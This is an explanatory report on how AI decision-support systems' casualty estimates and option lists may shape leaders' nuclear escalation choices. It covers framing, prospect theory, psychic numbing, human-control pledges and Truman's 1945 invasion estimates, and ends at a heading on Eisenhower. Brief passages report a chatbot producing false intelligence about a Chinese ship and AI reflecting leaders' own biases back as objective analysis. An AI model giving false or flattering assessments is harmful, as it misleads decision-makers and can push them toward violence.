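# How AI decision support presents casualty estimates, and how that affects human decisions to escalate

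## AI decision support, casualty estimates and escalation explained

AI decision support systems sort information, estimate outcomes or suggest options for a person who makes the decision. Armed forces use them to analyse intelligence and plan operations. In a crisis, leaders often receive an estimate of how many people an option would kill, and sometimes a win probability, the stated chance that the option achieves its military aim. Researchers want to know whether such numbers make leaders more willing to escalate, and whether it matters that an AI system supplied them.

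Escalation is a step that makes a conflict more violent or wider, up to the use of nuclear weapons. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), distinguishes three kinds. Deliberate escalation is intended by the state. Inadvertent escalation happens when a state crosses a rival's threshold without expecting to. Accidental escalation follows from a mistake or an unauthorised act. Casualty estimates matter most for deliberate escalation, because a leader weighs the likely harm before acting. Faulty intelligence can lead to all three kinds.

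### How an estimate reaches the person who decides

Suppose a government at war is considering a nuclear strike on a command bunker at the edge of a city. Analysts first use satellites, radars and intercepted messages to try to establish what the bunker holds and who is in it. AI is already used in this kind of work, and a mistake at this stage affects every later step. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, described a false report that a Chinese ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report circulated in the US military during that spring's war with Iran, and the military began to plan a response. An analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence on the cargo, and officials found the error only shortly before the planned boarding, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered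 US operation against Chinese ship* (2026).

Next comes the count of the dead. The basic arithmetic is simple. Planners divide the area around the explosion into rings, multiply the number of people in each ring by the share whom the blast would kill there, and add up the results:

deaths = N₁f₁ + N₂f₂ + N₃f₃ + …

where N is the population of a ring and f the fraction killed. The US Office of Technology Assessment, then a research agency of Congress, published one set of fractions in *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979). Where the blast pressure exceeds 12 pounds per square inch, 98% of people die and the rest suffer injuries. Between 5 and 12 pounds, half die and 40% are injured; between 2 and 5, the shares are 5% and 45%. Say the three rings hold 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000 people. Deaths then come to 98,000 + 100,000 + 20,000, or 218,000. The injured number another 262,000. So a briefing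 on this one strike could truthfully give 218,000 deaths or 480,000 casualties, because casualties include the wounded and missing and deaths do not. A reader who misses the difference is off by more than a factor of two.

The total also depends on factors that the headline number rarely reflects. A business district holds far more people at noon than at midnight. Blast fractions leave out later deaths from fallout, hunger and the loss of hospitals. Machine learning can help, for instance by estimating from imagery how many people occupy a district, and software can rerun the calculation under thousands of assumptions to produce a range. A person or program then has to condense that range into a line that a leader can take in.

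A win probability is less reliable. According to SIPRI's paper, predictive systems may do well where physical laws govern the outcome, such as where a ballistic missile will land, and fail where they must infer thoughts and intentions from actions. A "70% chance of success" can refer to destroying a bunker, which is mostly a physical question, or to making the enemy stop fighting, which depends largely on the enemy's intentions. Training data are another problem. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the gap between peacetime and crisis data as a key obstacle to using AI safely in nuclear decisions.

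The last product is the option set, the list of choices put before the decision-maker. It might include a strike on the bunker, a larger strike, a conventional attack and a no-launch option, which is an explicit entry for not using nuclear weapons. SIPRI sorts military decision support by function, and the functions roughly match the stages of this chain. Descriptive systems organise the data about the bunker, predictive systems estimate what a strike would do, and prescriptive systems recommend a course of action. Even a system that recommends nothing can still influence the decision. SIPRI notes that screen layout or the wording of a text could shape what leaders choose.

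### Three practices that share the name "framing"

People use "framing" to mean at least three ways of steering a choice, and much confusion about the evidence comes from not distinguishing them.

One way presentation can affect a decision is through wording. A change in choice caused by how the same facts are described is called a framing effect. In a well-known problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, a disease threatens 600 people, and the same programme can be described as one under which 200 will be saved or one under which 400 will die. Prospect theory, their account of risky choice, predicts which way the wording will shift people's choices. In a military briefing, the equivalent would be describing the same plan as having a 90% chance of success or a 10% chance of failure.

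Another is selection, the choice of which facts to show. A briefing on the bunker might state how many of the government's own soldiers the strike would save and how many civilians the blast would kill, but omit the harvest failure that follows. Every sentence could be true, yet its reader might choose differently from the reader of a fuller briefing without either of them reasoning badly. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that the benefits of striking already weigh more with people, because saving troops or ending a war is easy to picture, while climatic change, mass displacement and starvation feel remote. They also describe psychic numbing, the weakening of feeling for each life as the number of victims grows. Because of it, adding the omitted deaths to the briefing may move a reader less than one would expect.

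People often judge an option by comparing it with the others on offer, which psychologists call comparative evaluation, so the set of options presented can also affect their choice. Slovic and Lin report a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults about a hypothetical war with Iran. When the only nuclear option was a strike expected to kill 2 million civilians, 27.6% preferred it to continuing the ground war. Participants later saw it next to a strike that would kill 100,000. Although neither strike's description had changed, support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, and combined support for the two strikes rose to 40%.

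Rewording a briefing leaves its information unchanged, but adding an option does not. The reader learns at least that planners think the new option feasible, and perhaps that they think it respectable. The two changes need different remedies when AI is involved. Software could check for lopsided wording by printing both versions, 200 saved and 400 dead, but no such check exists for an option that nobody listed. Some of what researchers count as a benefit of AI also comes from changing the list of options. *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) summarises an argument by the philosopher Karina Vold, who suggests that decision support could sharpen strategic reasoning by limiting and prioritising the possible courses of action. It could, but whoever limits the list also makes part of the decision.

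### How a US president would decide on nuclear use

In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, without the agreement of Congress or the secretary of defense. SIPRI describes France and Russia as following the same model, while China may require a collective body's approval.

Former officials have outlined how an American president would order a nuclear strike after a missile warning. If satellites detected the heat of missile launches and radars then tracked the warheads, officers would assess the warning. They would connect the president to a conference with senior commanders and whichever civilian advisers they could reach. A military aide who stays near the president carries the "football", a briefcase containing a summary of prepared strike options. Robert Patterson, who carried it for Bill Clinton, has compared the summary to a diner's breakfast menu.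 The president would hear the assessment, discuss the options, choose one, and read out a code from a card to prove identity. The military would then send the order to the launch crews. Land-based missiles could leave their silos within minutes, after which nobody could call them back.

A US president would have only minutes to decide how to respond to a nuclear missile attack. A missile from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast takes perhaps half that or less. Detecting the attack, assessing it and transmitting orders use up much of that time. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoir *An American Life* (1990) of having six minutes to decide; other accounts allow up to about ten. The pressure is greatest in states that keep forces ready to fire on warning of an attack, before the warheads land, as SIPRI says Russia and the United States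 do. A president deciding that quickly has no time to ask how an analyst arrived at a number.

A leader considering using nuclear weapons first during a conventional war has more time to decide. There may be days, several briefings, and a chance to send an estimate back with questions. Casualty estimates can probably affect this decision more than a decision made after a missile warning, when the debate would be about whether the attack is real and whether the country's own missiles will survive it. The president can decline to launch in either situation, but being free to decline is different from seeing that option listed with its consequences.

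### What governments have promised about human control

No nuclear power has shown much interest in letting a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Erskine and Miller, who study AI and decisions to go to war, write that the idea of fully automating nuclear use "seems to have died a rapid death". In a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, France, the United Kingdom and the United States pledged to keep human control over nuclear use. In September 2024, at a summit on military AI in Seoul, 61 states supported a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" that contains a similar principle. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that November that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. By SIPRI's count in June 2025, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states had explicitly stated that they intended to keep human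 control.

Much less is public about how AI is used in nuclear command, control and communications, the network that carries warnings to leaders and orders to forces. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote in June that nuclear applications were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, though work continued in areas such as the network's cybersecurity. The department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used AI for intelligence and planning in Iran. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes American early-warning systems as semi-automated, with human operators interpreting the incoming data. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit is examining AI that would combine satellite, radar and other data to identify threats, and in 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning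 software to reduce false missile tracks.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* gives a more alarming assessment, warning that integration is under way without the safety frameworks to manage it. The two assessments are compatible, because integration can be a low priority and still move faster than its safeguards. It is not publicly known whether any AI helps draft the strike options in the president's briefcase or the estimates beside them.

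SIPRI stresses that conventional and nuclear forces share equipment. American early-warning satellites, for example, are used to detect both kinds of attack. An AI-written assessment that was never meant for nuclear use can therefore influence a nuclear decision by shaping what decision-makers believe about the enemy.

### Who writes the briefing

The Biden–Xi agreement is a commitment to human control, so Chatham House overstates it by describing it as an agreement to keep AI out of launch decisions. A president who reads a language model's summary and another model's casualty estimate before choosing has kept control in the sense of the Lima statement, even though AI contributed to the decision.

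The American and Seoul texts go further on paper. Both call for a human role in actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, and "informing" covers the briefing. But the phrase does not settle how large that role must be. The human could be the analyst who worked out the estimate or a duty officer who only forwarded it. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues more generally that a broad political principle must be turned into operational safeguards before human launch authority means much.

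Erskine and Miller warn that leaders may formally stay in the loop but end up only endorsing outputs that they can neither understand nor audit. They also doubt that there will be a single loop, because the American intelligence community consists of 18 organisations, many of them rivals, and each may come to use its own systems. A president could then face several machine-made assessments that disagree, or a merged one that hides the disagreement. Competing assessments might be the better outcome, if there is enough time to compare them.

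The effect of an AI's advice depends on how people use it. They may follow advice that their own checks would show to be wrong (automation bias) or reject advice that is right (algorithm aversion). Both can occur in the same organisation, and which is more common among people who advise on war would have to be measured. In *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo (2026) writes that AI may also amplify leaders' biases by handing their own assumptions back to them "with the authority of objective analysis". This effect would not show up as a change of mind, because the AI would be reinforcing what the leader already believed.

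### Breaking the question into links

The claim that AI casualty estimates push leaders towards escalation rests on several linked claims, and people often cite evidence for one of them as if it supported the whole argument.

The link from presentation to choice is about whether the number of dead, the win probability and the mix of options in a briefing change what people choose, regardless of who wrote it. The survey on Iran provides evidence about this link, but not about machines. The link from machine source to trust is about whether people give a figure more or less weight when they believe that software produced it. Researchers can study that with medical scans or sales forecasts, though the results may not carry over to a war room.

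The policy debate is about the combined link. To test it, researchers would write one briefing and independently vary whether it includes the estimate of deaths and whether participants believe that an AI or a human staff produced it. Suppose that adding a low estimate raises the share who choose to strike by 10 percentage points when participants believe the author is human and by 18 when they believe it is an AI. The 8-point difference is the additional effect of the estimate when it is attributed to an AI. A difference of zero would mean that the estimate has the same effect whichever author it is attributed to, while a negative difference would mean that it has less effect when attributed to an AI because leaders' distrust of AI restrains them.

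## What theories of choice predict

To interpret an experiment like that, researchers need some idea of how an estimate of deaths should affect a choice. Theories of choice make conflicting predictions on this. The oldest, expected utility, implies that the wording of a briefing should have no effect.

### Expected utility and the disease problem

An expected-utility chooser gives each possible outcome a number for how good or bad it is, called its utility. The chooser multiplies each utility by the probability of the outcome, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total:

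U = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

where x is an outcome, u(x) its utility and p its probability. Wording does not appear in the sum, so two briefings that give the same outcomes the same probabilities should lead to the same choice. The theory is permissive about values. A leader may count a foreign civilian's death as heavily as a soldier's or a tenth as heavily, and may think the millionth death worse than the first. Whatever those values are, a new description of the same facts should not reverse the leader's preference.

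The theory of choice under risk grew out of a logical analysis of games of chance and was meant for an idealised decision-maker, as Tversky and Kahneman note in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*. Their disease problem showed how far real people depart from the theory. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), they gave each wording of the problem to a different group of students at two North American universities, who chose between a sure option and a gamble.

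| Wording | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | 200 will be saved: 72% chose it | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is: 28% |
| Deaths (155 students) | 400 will die: 22% chose it | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do: 78% |

Every option in the table has the same expected result, 200 people alive and 400 dead, but support for the sure option fell by 50 percentage points when the wording changed. University faculty and physicians showed the same reversal.

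In the disease problem, describing the outcomes as deaths made the students prefer the gamble. A briefing that dwells on the soldiers who are certain to die in a war should therefore push a leader towards whichever option looks like the gamble. Often that is the strike, which might end the war or might bring retaliation. But a leader who sees the strike as the sure way to stop the dying, and the ground war as the gamble, should lean towards the ground war. The survey about Iran gave a single death toll for each option and no odds, so its results can't be predicted from the disease problem alone.

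### Prospect theory applied to deaths

Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect theory*, proposed a different account. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, usually the present state of affairs, and each further unit of gain or loss matters less to them than the one before. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, later fitted a formula to this pattern. For a loss of size x, the value is

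v(x) = −2.25 x^0.88

In prospect theory, a gain of size x has a value of x^0.88. A loss of the same size hurts a little over twice as much as the gain pleases, because the formula for losses includes a multiplier. Since the exponent is below 1, each additional unit of loss hurts less than the one before.

Let x be the number of a country's own soldiers who will die if a war goes on, and suppose a nuclear strike would save 8,000 of them. The value the formula gives those 8,000 lives depends on how many soldiers would die anyway.

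| Strike cuts soldiers' deaths | Lives saved | Loss removed, before the 2.25 multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| From 8,000 to 0 | 8,000 | 2,721 |
| From 20,000 to 12,000 | 8,000 | 6,094 − 3,888 = 2,206 |
| From 40,000 to 32,000 | 8,000 | 11,215 − 9,216 = 1,999 |

Cutting deaths from 8,000 to zero removes about 2,720 units of loss, and cutting them from 20,000 to 12,000 removes about 2,210, or 19% less. The multiplier raises both figures in the same proportion, so the 19% difference stays the same. A strike should therefore win more support when it would reduce a country's deaths to zero than when it would prevent the same number of deaths out of a larger toll. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic and colleagues, 2026), the full report of the Iran survey, tested and confirmed this prediction.

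That success is weaker evidence for the formula than it looks. The calculation assumes that people measure outcomes from zero deaths, but someone who already expected 20,000 deaths would see 8,000 survivors as a gain, worth the same as any other 8,000 survivors. People may also respond to proportions, since the first strike saves everyone at risk and the second only 40%, or they may put a special value on eliminating a danger completely. Both of these explanations predict the same result as the formula. The numbers in the formula also come from choices about money, not lives. They are medians from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford who chose between gambles for sums of up to $400.

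The theory's second departure from expected utility is that people overweight small probabilities and underweight moderate and high ones. On the curve fitted in 1992, a 50% chance of a loss carries a weight of about 0.45. Together with the flattening value curve, this leads to the theory's most direct prediction about escalation, which is that commanders will risk more expected deaths for a chance of avoiding certain ones. Suppose a commander must choose between losing 8,000 soldiers for certain and ordering a strike with even odds of losing nobody or provoking a retaliation that kills many more. A commander minimizing expected deaths would refuse the strike if the retaliation would kill more than 16,000. Under the fitted curves, the commander would accept the strike until that toll reached roughly 19,600, at which point the strike's expected deaths exceed the certain loss by about 1,800.

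A person's willingness to gamble depends on the reference point from which they measure gains and losses. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of a gambler who has lost $140 during an afternoon at the races and is considering a $10 bet at long odds. If he measures from the start of the afternoon, the bet is a chance to break even, which makes it more tempting. Bets on long shots are most popular in the last race of the day. Likewise, a leader who still measures losses from before the war should become more willing to gamble as deaths increase, while one who has accepted those deaths as past should not. A briefing that opens with the running total of soldiers killed could therefore encourage escalation, even if that total has no bearing on what a proposed strike would do.

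### Why a certain win counts for more than a likely one

Decision weights also apply to win probabilities. On the 1992 curve for gains, raising the chance of success from 50% to 60% adds about 0.05 to its weight, while raising it from 90% to 100% adds about 0.29. A leader whose choices fit this curve would therefore respond several times more strongly to a briefing that changes "very likely" to "certain" than to an equal increase in the middle of the scale.

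Certainty also influenced choices when lives were at stake. Most of Tversky and Kahneman's respondents preferred an 80% chance of losing 100 lives to a sure loss of 75. When the researchers divided both probabilities by ten, most preferred a 10% chance of losing 75 lives to an 8% chance of losing 100.

In a further version, respondents learned that there was a 10% chance that a particular virus was responsible, and that lives were at risk only if it was. In that case, one programme would certainly lose 75 lives and the other had an 80% chance of losing 100. Overall, the choice was again between a 10% chance of losing 75 lives and an 8% chance of losing 100. But people ignored the 90% chance that the virus was not responsible and chose as if the 75 deaths were certain. Tversky and Kahneman called this the pseudocertainty effect.

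Military estimates are often conditional. For example, a strike might be certain to destroy an enemy bunker if the intelligence about its location is correct, and there might be a 60% chance that it is. The strike then has a 60% chance of success, but a reader who ignores the condition will treat success as certain. Software could easily produce such estimates if one program modelled the blast and another estimated the chance that the intelligence was correct. Multiplying the two probabilities before anyone sees them would remove this problem.

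### Psychic numbing

The formula from the money gambles predicts more sensitivity to very large death tolls than people show. An exponent of 0.88 implies that 2 million deaths should feel about 14 times as bad as 100,000. But in the Iran survey, support for a strike was only four percentage points lower when it would kill 2 million civilians than when it would kill 100,000. The exponent would have to be about 0.23 for the larger toll to feel just twice as bad.

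Psychic numbing is a stronger claim than prospect theory's flattening curve. In *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age*, Slovic and Lin (2020) contrast how people should value lives with how they do. If every noncombatant's life has equal value, the value of protecting a group should rise in proportion to its size. If the losses threaten a people with extinction, the value should rise more and more steeply, because each remaining life matters to the group's survival. People's feelings instead rise most steeply with the first life and then flatten, so that 88 people in danger feel much like 87. Sometimes feelings fall as the number grows, which Slovic and Lin call compassion collapse.

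Numbing can lead a leader to favour escalation. For example, if a strike would save 8,000 soldiers and kill 100,000 foreign civilians, an exponent of 0.23 gives the civilian deaths only 1.8 times the weight of the soldiers' deaths, although there are 12.5 times as many. A leader who cares twice as much about a compatriot as about a foreigner would then favour the strike. Without numbing, a leader would favour it only if they valued a soldier more than 12.5 times as highly as a civilian. A briefing may include both a military toll in the thousands and a civilian toll in the hundreds of thousands, and each additional death adds more weight to the smaller toll than to the larger one.

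Numbing could also affect legal judgments. The laws of war forbid attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage, but people must judge what counts as excessive. Slovic and Lin argued in 2020 that planners who feel too little for the millionth victim could approve an enormous death toll while sincerely believing that they were following the law. Slovic and Lin also describe a 1981 proposal by the negotiation expert Roger Fisher to implant the code a president needs for a nuclear attack near the heart of a volunteer, whom the president would have to kill to get it. Some people objected that this would distort the president's judgment. But if that judgment already took account of millions of deaths, one more should hardly change it.

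However, support could stay flat as the death toll rises even if people were not numb to the deaths. If 70% of people rejected any nuclear attack on a city on principle and the rest would accept any death toll to win a war, support would be 30% at every toll, however keenly everyone felt the deaths. The collapse in support for the 2-million strike once people saw it beside a smaller one is better evidence of numbing, since it shows that many of its supporters cared about the difference when they could see it. A study could separate numbing from fixed views by asking people how bad each toll would be as well as which option they preferred.

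### Comparison and prominence

The idea behind comparative evaluation is that some quantities are hard to judge alone. Few people have any sense of what 100,000 deaths are like, but anyone can tell that 100,000 is less than 2 million. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* describes two ways this could affect a leader. In the decoy effect, adding a clearly worse option makes an existing one more attractive, as when planners put a larger strike beside a smaller one. In the second, adding a less terrible strike to a list whose only strike is unacceptable may lead people who had refused to use nuclear weapons to accept the smaller strike as a lesser evil.

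Both routes lead towards escalation if the leader chooses the smaller strike instead of no strike. Comparison can also save lives by moving someone who was going to strike anyway to the less lethal option. The effects on whether a war goes nuclear and on how many people die can therefore be opposite. Slovic and Lin give an example of the escalation risk in their 2026 essay, warning that a Pentagon review intended to give the president more nuclear options could lower the threshold for using one.

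People can also compare the lives lost and saved within a single option. If 40,000 soldiers are at risk, a strike that saves them but kills 100,000 foreign civilians kills 2.5 civilians for each soldier saved. If the strike kills 2 million, the ratio is 50 to 1. As the soldiers' toll rises, someone who judges by ratios should find the smaller strike easier to accept but remain reluctant to accept the larger one, a difference that numbing alone does not predict.

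The prominence effect is people's tendency, when values conflict, to choose the option that does best on the consideration they find easiest to defend, even if they would give the other considerations more weight when asked about trade-offs directly. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) demonstrated it with two road safety programmes. One would cost $55 million and leave 500 casualties a year, and the other would cost $12 million and leave 570. About two-thirds of respondents chose the safer, more expensive programme. Other respondents saw the same table with one cost missing and filled in the figure that would make the programmes equally good. Only a few per cent of them gave an answer that implied a preference for the safer one.

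In a crisis, security is usually the easiest consideration to defend. A president may sincerely believe that foreign civilians matter and still order a strike that protects soldiers, because protecting soldiers is easy to justify. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, includes the prominence effect among four biases that she thinks endanger nuclear stability, especially under leaders whom few institutions restrain. If the effect works as the theory suggests, a more precise count of foreign deaths will change little, because the decision rests on security. Researchers can test for numbing by varying the death toll. To test for prominence, they would have to ask the same leaders how many civilian deaths would outweigh the loss of 100 soldiers, then see whether their choices matched their answers.

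The theory does not require security to be the prominent consideration. For many people it could be the rule against using nuclear weapons, and then the same mechanism would produce restraint. Several theories of choice share this weakness as guides to escalation, because they describe how people simplify a choice but do not predict which simple reason will decide it.

### The case that exact numbers encourage caution

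Nuclear deterrence depends on the expectation that leaders who understand the consequences of an attack will decide against it. On this view, a briefing that gives "heavy civilian losses" is more dangerous than one that gives 218,000 deaths, because readers can take the vague phrase to mean whatever toll is convenient. Readers given a number are more likely to do arithmetic, which uses what psychologists call slow thinking, the deliberate kind that can correct a first impulse. A written estimate also creates a record, and leaders who expect to answer for a decision have reason to take the estimate seriously.

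The caution argument is sound, but it applies to every number in the briefing. An estimate of foreign deaths makes clear the harm a strike would do, while an estimate of soldiers' deaths makes clear the harm of holding back. Prospect theory and the caution argument can therefore agree that the estimate of soldiers' deaths encourages escalation, but they disagree about the effect of the estimate of foreign deaths. If the caution argument is right, people who read a large civilian toll should support the strike less than people who read only a vague phrase, and support should keep falling as the toll rises. Numbing allows an initial drop but predicts little further change.

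After seeing the tolls of 100,000 and 2 million side by side, 59 participants in the Iran survey switched from supporting a nuclear strike to supporting the ground war, as the caution argument would predict. One explained that they would not want 100,000 civilians killed, "let alone 2 million". But 208 others switched from the ground war to the smaller nuclear strike, so the comparison made more people willing to use nuclear weapons than it deterred. This result does not show how seeing an exact number affects people's choices by itself, because everyone in both groups had already seen at least one.

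### How much of framing is ordinary reading

Critics of framing research accept that answers change with the wording but question whether the change shows a failure of reason. In the disease problem, the statement that 200 people will be saved leaves out the other 400, while the description of the gamble accounts for everyone. A reader could reasonably take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 will die" to mean at least 400. Under those readings the two statements describe different programmes, and it makes sense to prefer the sure option under the first wording and the gamble under the second.

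In *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (2014), David Mandel, a psychologist at Canada's defence research agency, tested whether the framing effect depends on how people interpret the numbers. When he specified that exactly 200 people would be saved or exactly 400 would die, the effect disappeared. It returned when he wrote "at least". Most participants who read the usual wording said they had understood the numbers as minimums. But in *Framing Effects Are Robust to Linguistic Disambiguation* (2016), Chick, Reyna and Corbin still found the effect after trying to remove the ambiguity. Differences in interpretation probably explain part of the effect, but how much is still disputed.

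Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie raised another objection in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006). Speakers are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full, so their wording gives listeners information about the glass. An adviser who describes a plan by its 10% chance of failure, rather than its 90% chance of success, may be hinting at doubts. A leader who responds to the hint is using evidence about the adviser's opinion.

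A leader can reasonably infer a warning from a human adviser's choice to say "10% chance of failure". A language model might choose the same words because of its training data or the phrasing of a question, without any assessment behind the choice. A leader who makes the same inference could then see a warning where there was none. Experiments that use only human-written briefings would not reveal this error.

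The average framing effect is also smaller than the famous disease problem suggests. Anton Kühberger's *The Influence of Framing on Risky Decisions* (1998) combined 230 results from 136 papers with nearly 30,000 participants. It found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations, roughly equivalent to 57% of people choosing the sure option under one wording and 43% under the other. In 2018, Alexander Steiger and Kühberger reanalysed the data with a method that corrects for missing unpublished results and estimated 0.52, equivalent to about 62% against 38%. When the Many Labs project repeated the disease problem with thousands of participants in 2014, the effect was about 0.6, roughly half its original size. The effect is real and large enough to change a close decision, but it would rarely change a firm view. Changing the list of options can affect choices more, and the critics' arguments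 about equivalent wording do not apply there.

### Arguments about machine-made estimates

None of the theories so far accounts for who or what produced the estimate. Slovic and Lin connect them to AI by arguing that accurate information does not prevent the errors these theories describe. Participants in the Iran survey had explicit casualty figures that they had no reason to doubt, yet they showed numbing in one part of the survey and a preference for the "better" bomb in another. A more accurate AI system would have given them the same kind of number. In a hypothetical exercise that Slovic and Lin describe, an AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official interprets the movement as possible preparation. If this is a mistake, it lies in the official's interpretation and not in the AI's detection. AI also produces more of these reports, and produces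 them faster, than people can absorb.

This is a convincing argument against relying on accuracy alone, but it does not show that AI makes matters worse than a human staff with the same figures would. Any extra harm would have to come from something AI changes, such as the volume of material, the time available, or readers' confidence in it.

Generative AI might make a disaster seem more likely, because a model can produce hundreds of detailed stories about how a crisis could turn nuclear, and people tend to judge an event as more probable when they can easily imagine it. Planners who have read fifty versions of a Chinese nuclear strike in a conflict over Taiwan may start to expect one, even if it is only a remote possibility. If they raise alert levels in response, China could see that as a sign of hostile intent and raise its own. A model may also present a guess about an enemy's intentions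 in the same polished prose as a fact about a missile's range. Critics of generative AI in nuclear crises worry that both effects would lead leaders to take fewer options seriously, although the evidence for this consists largely of reasoning and invented scenarios.

McDermott's reason for distrusting any confident forecast of a nuclear war, whoever makes it, is that nuclear crises give forecasters almost no feedback on their predictions. Weather forecasters are good at predicting rain over the next few days because they make predictions often and quickly find out whether they were right.

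In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an essay for the London defence institute RUSI, Leo Keay sees more benefit. He uses a language model to map how a conflict could develop and to expose assumptions that planners had not noticed, and he thinks critics are wrong to judge AI by whether it can predict a war. He gives the model doctrine, historical cases and findings from war games, requires it to weigh escalation against restraint, and runs the same crisis hundreds of times. In his simulations, nuclear use tends to come when a country is about to lose a conventional war rather than when its survival is at stake, and it seldom brings a clear victory. A leader who believed that one limited strike would end a war might learn from these results.

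The first of those findings fits prospect theory, since a leader facing certain defeat is like the gambler before the last race. The simulations' independent support is harder to judge. Keay reports that tabletop exercises and political-military analysis led him to the same conclusion, but the materials he gave the model included war-game findings, so some agreement was to be expected. This objection does not undermine his broader point that nuclear strategists already rely on a handful of crises and small war games, and that refusing to use AI would not add to that thin evidence.

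The same output could be Keay's map or the critics' flood of scenarios, depending on how it affects planners. The evidence would favour Keay if planners who explored hundreds of simulated crises went on to propose more non-nuclear options, give wider ranges for their casualty estimates, and change their minds when an assumption failed. It would favour the critics if those planners came to rate nuclear war as more likely than the simulations implied, or asked for strike options sooner than planners who worked without AI.

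AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that leaders are unlikely to consult AI about a nuclear strike. Politicians are confident in their own judgment, so they would not hand over the most important decision of their lives or blindly follow a machine's advice against their own views. The essay also argues that the armed forces have little need for AI in planning nuclear strikes, because the targets are large and mostly chosen in advance. According to the essay, the danger comes from arms races, misjudgments of an enemy's AI, and weapons that leave less time to decide.

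Leaders are unlikely to defer completely to AI, but a casualty estimate can affect their decisions even if they don't defer to it. A president who trusts nobody else's judgment must still get the number of dead from somewhere, and framing, numbing and comparison all affect people who make up their own minds. The essay notes that leaders under pressure tend to fix on the first ideas raised. If one of those ideas comes from an AI-written summary, the summary will influence even a leader who never asked for AI advice. Futurism also quotes an expert who has heard senior American commanders ask for someone to bring them the results of war games during a crisis, which is some evidence of demand further down the chain of command.

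Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, draws a similar lesson from the false report about the Chinese ship, which people came close to acting on despite being involved at every stage. The AI Frontiers position holds only if leaders who receive an AI-written estimate make the same choices as leaders who receive none, or discard the estimate when it conflicts with their prior view. Slovic and Lin's position requires that the estimate change choices even among people who say they gave it no special trust. Researchers could not determine which position is right by interviewing leaders, who would insist in either case that the decision had been their own.

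## How leaders responded to casualty figures from 1945 to the 1980s

Declassified records are better evidence than interviews of how the presentation of estimates affects leaders' decisions, because they often show which estimate a leader received and what the leader did next. Human staffs produced nearly all of the estimates, so the records cannot show whether leaders would have treated a machine's figures differently. Most of the records are American because the United States has released far more about its nuclear planning than other nuclear powers have.

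### Truman and the invasion of Japan

On 18 June 1945, Harry Truman met his military chiefs to decide whether to invade Kyushu, the southernmost of Japan's main islands. He had asked for an estimate of the losses. Three days earlier, planners for the Joint Chiefs of Staff had estimated that landings in southern Kyushu and then near Tokyo would cause 193,500 American casualties, including 40,000 deaths. A further landing in northwestern Kyushu would raise the total to 220,000 casualties, including 46,000 deaths.

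Truman probably never saw that table. According to the minutes in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the State Department's documentary series, General George Marshall read out a paper that gave no total because losses in the Pacific had varied too much. He said instead that casualties in the first 30 days on Kyushu should not exceed those in the campaign for Luzon in the Philippines, which were about 31,000. Admiral William Leahy thought Okinawa was a better guide, because the Americans had lost 35% of their force there. Marshall put the Kyushu force at 766,700. A 35% loss would have meant about 268,000 casualties, but the minutes do not record anyone making that calculation. Truman approved the invasion and said he hoped to avoid "an Okinawa from one end of Japan to the other".

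Much larger numbers appeared after the war. Henry Stimson, the wartime secretary of war, wrote in *Harper's* in 1947 that he had been told to expect over a million American casualties. Truman's 1955 memoirs gave a figure of half a million American deaths. The historian Barton Bernstein compared these claims with wartime staff papers in *A Postwar Myth* (1986) and concluded that the half-million figure was created later and helped justify the atomic bombings.

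Other historians disagree. D. M. Giangreco, in *"A Score of Bloody Okinawas and Iwo Jimas"* (2003), showed that Truman had read a memorandum from former president Herbert Hoover, who thought an early peace could save between 500,000 and a million American lives. Truman sent it to Stimson and other senior officials for comment, so the large figure circulated before Hiroshima. Army planners who reviewed the figure thought it far too high. Richard Frank's *Downfall* (1999) adds that intercepted Japanese messages showed Japan heavily reinforcing Kyushu in July and early August, so by the time of the bombings, the June estimates used an outdated count of the defenders.

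Historians have not settled which number Truman believed, and settling it would not show how much the number influenced him. The June meeting was about whether to invade, and the minutes record no choice between an invasion and the bomb. Bernstein has argued that American leaders had long assumed they would use the bomb once it was ready, and so did not need a high estimate to persuade them. Directly comparing deaths from an invasion with deaths from the bomb became the standard account only after Stimson's article. Survey experiments modelled on Truman's choice, such as those in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, therefore test a clearer choice than the one he faced in June.

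### Eisenhower's limit

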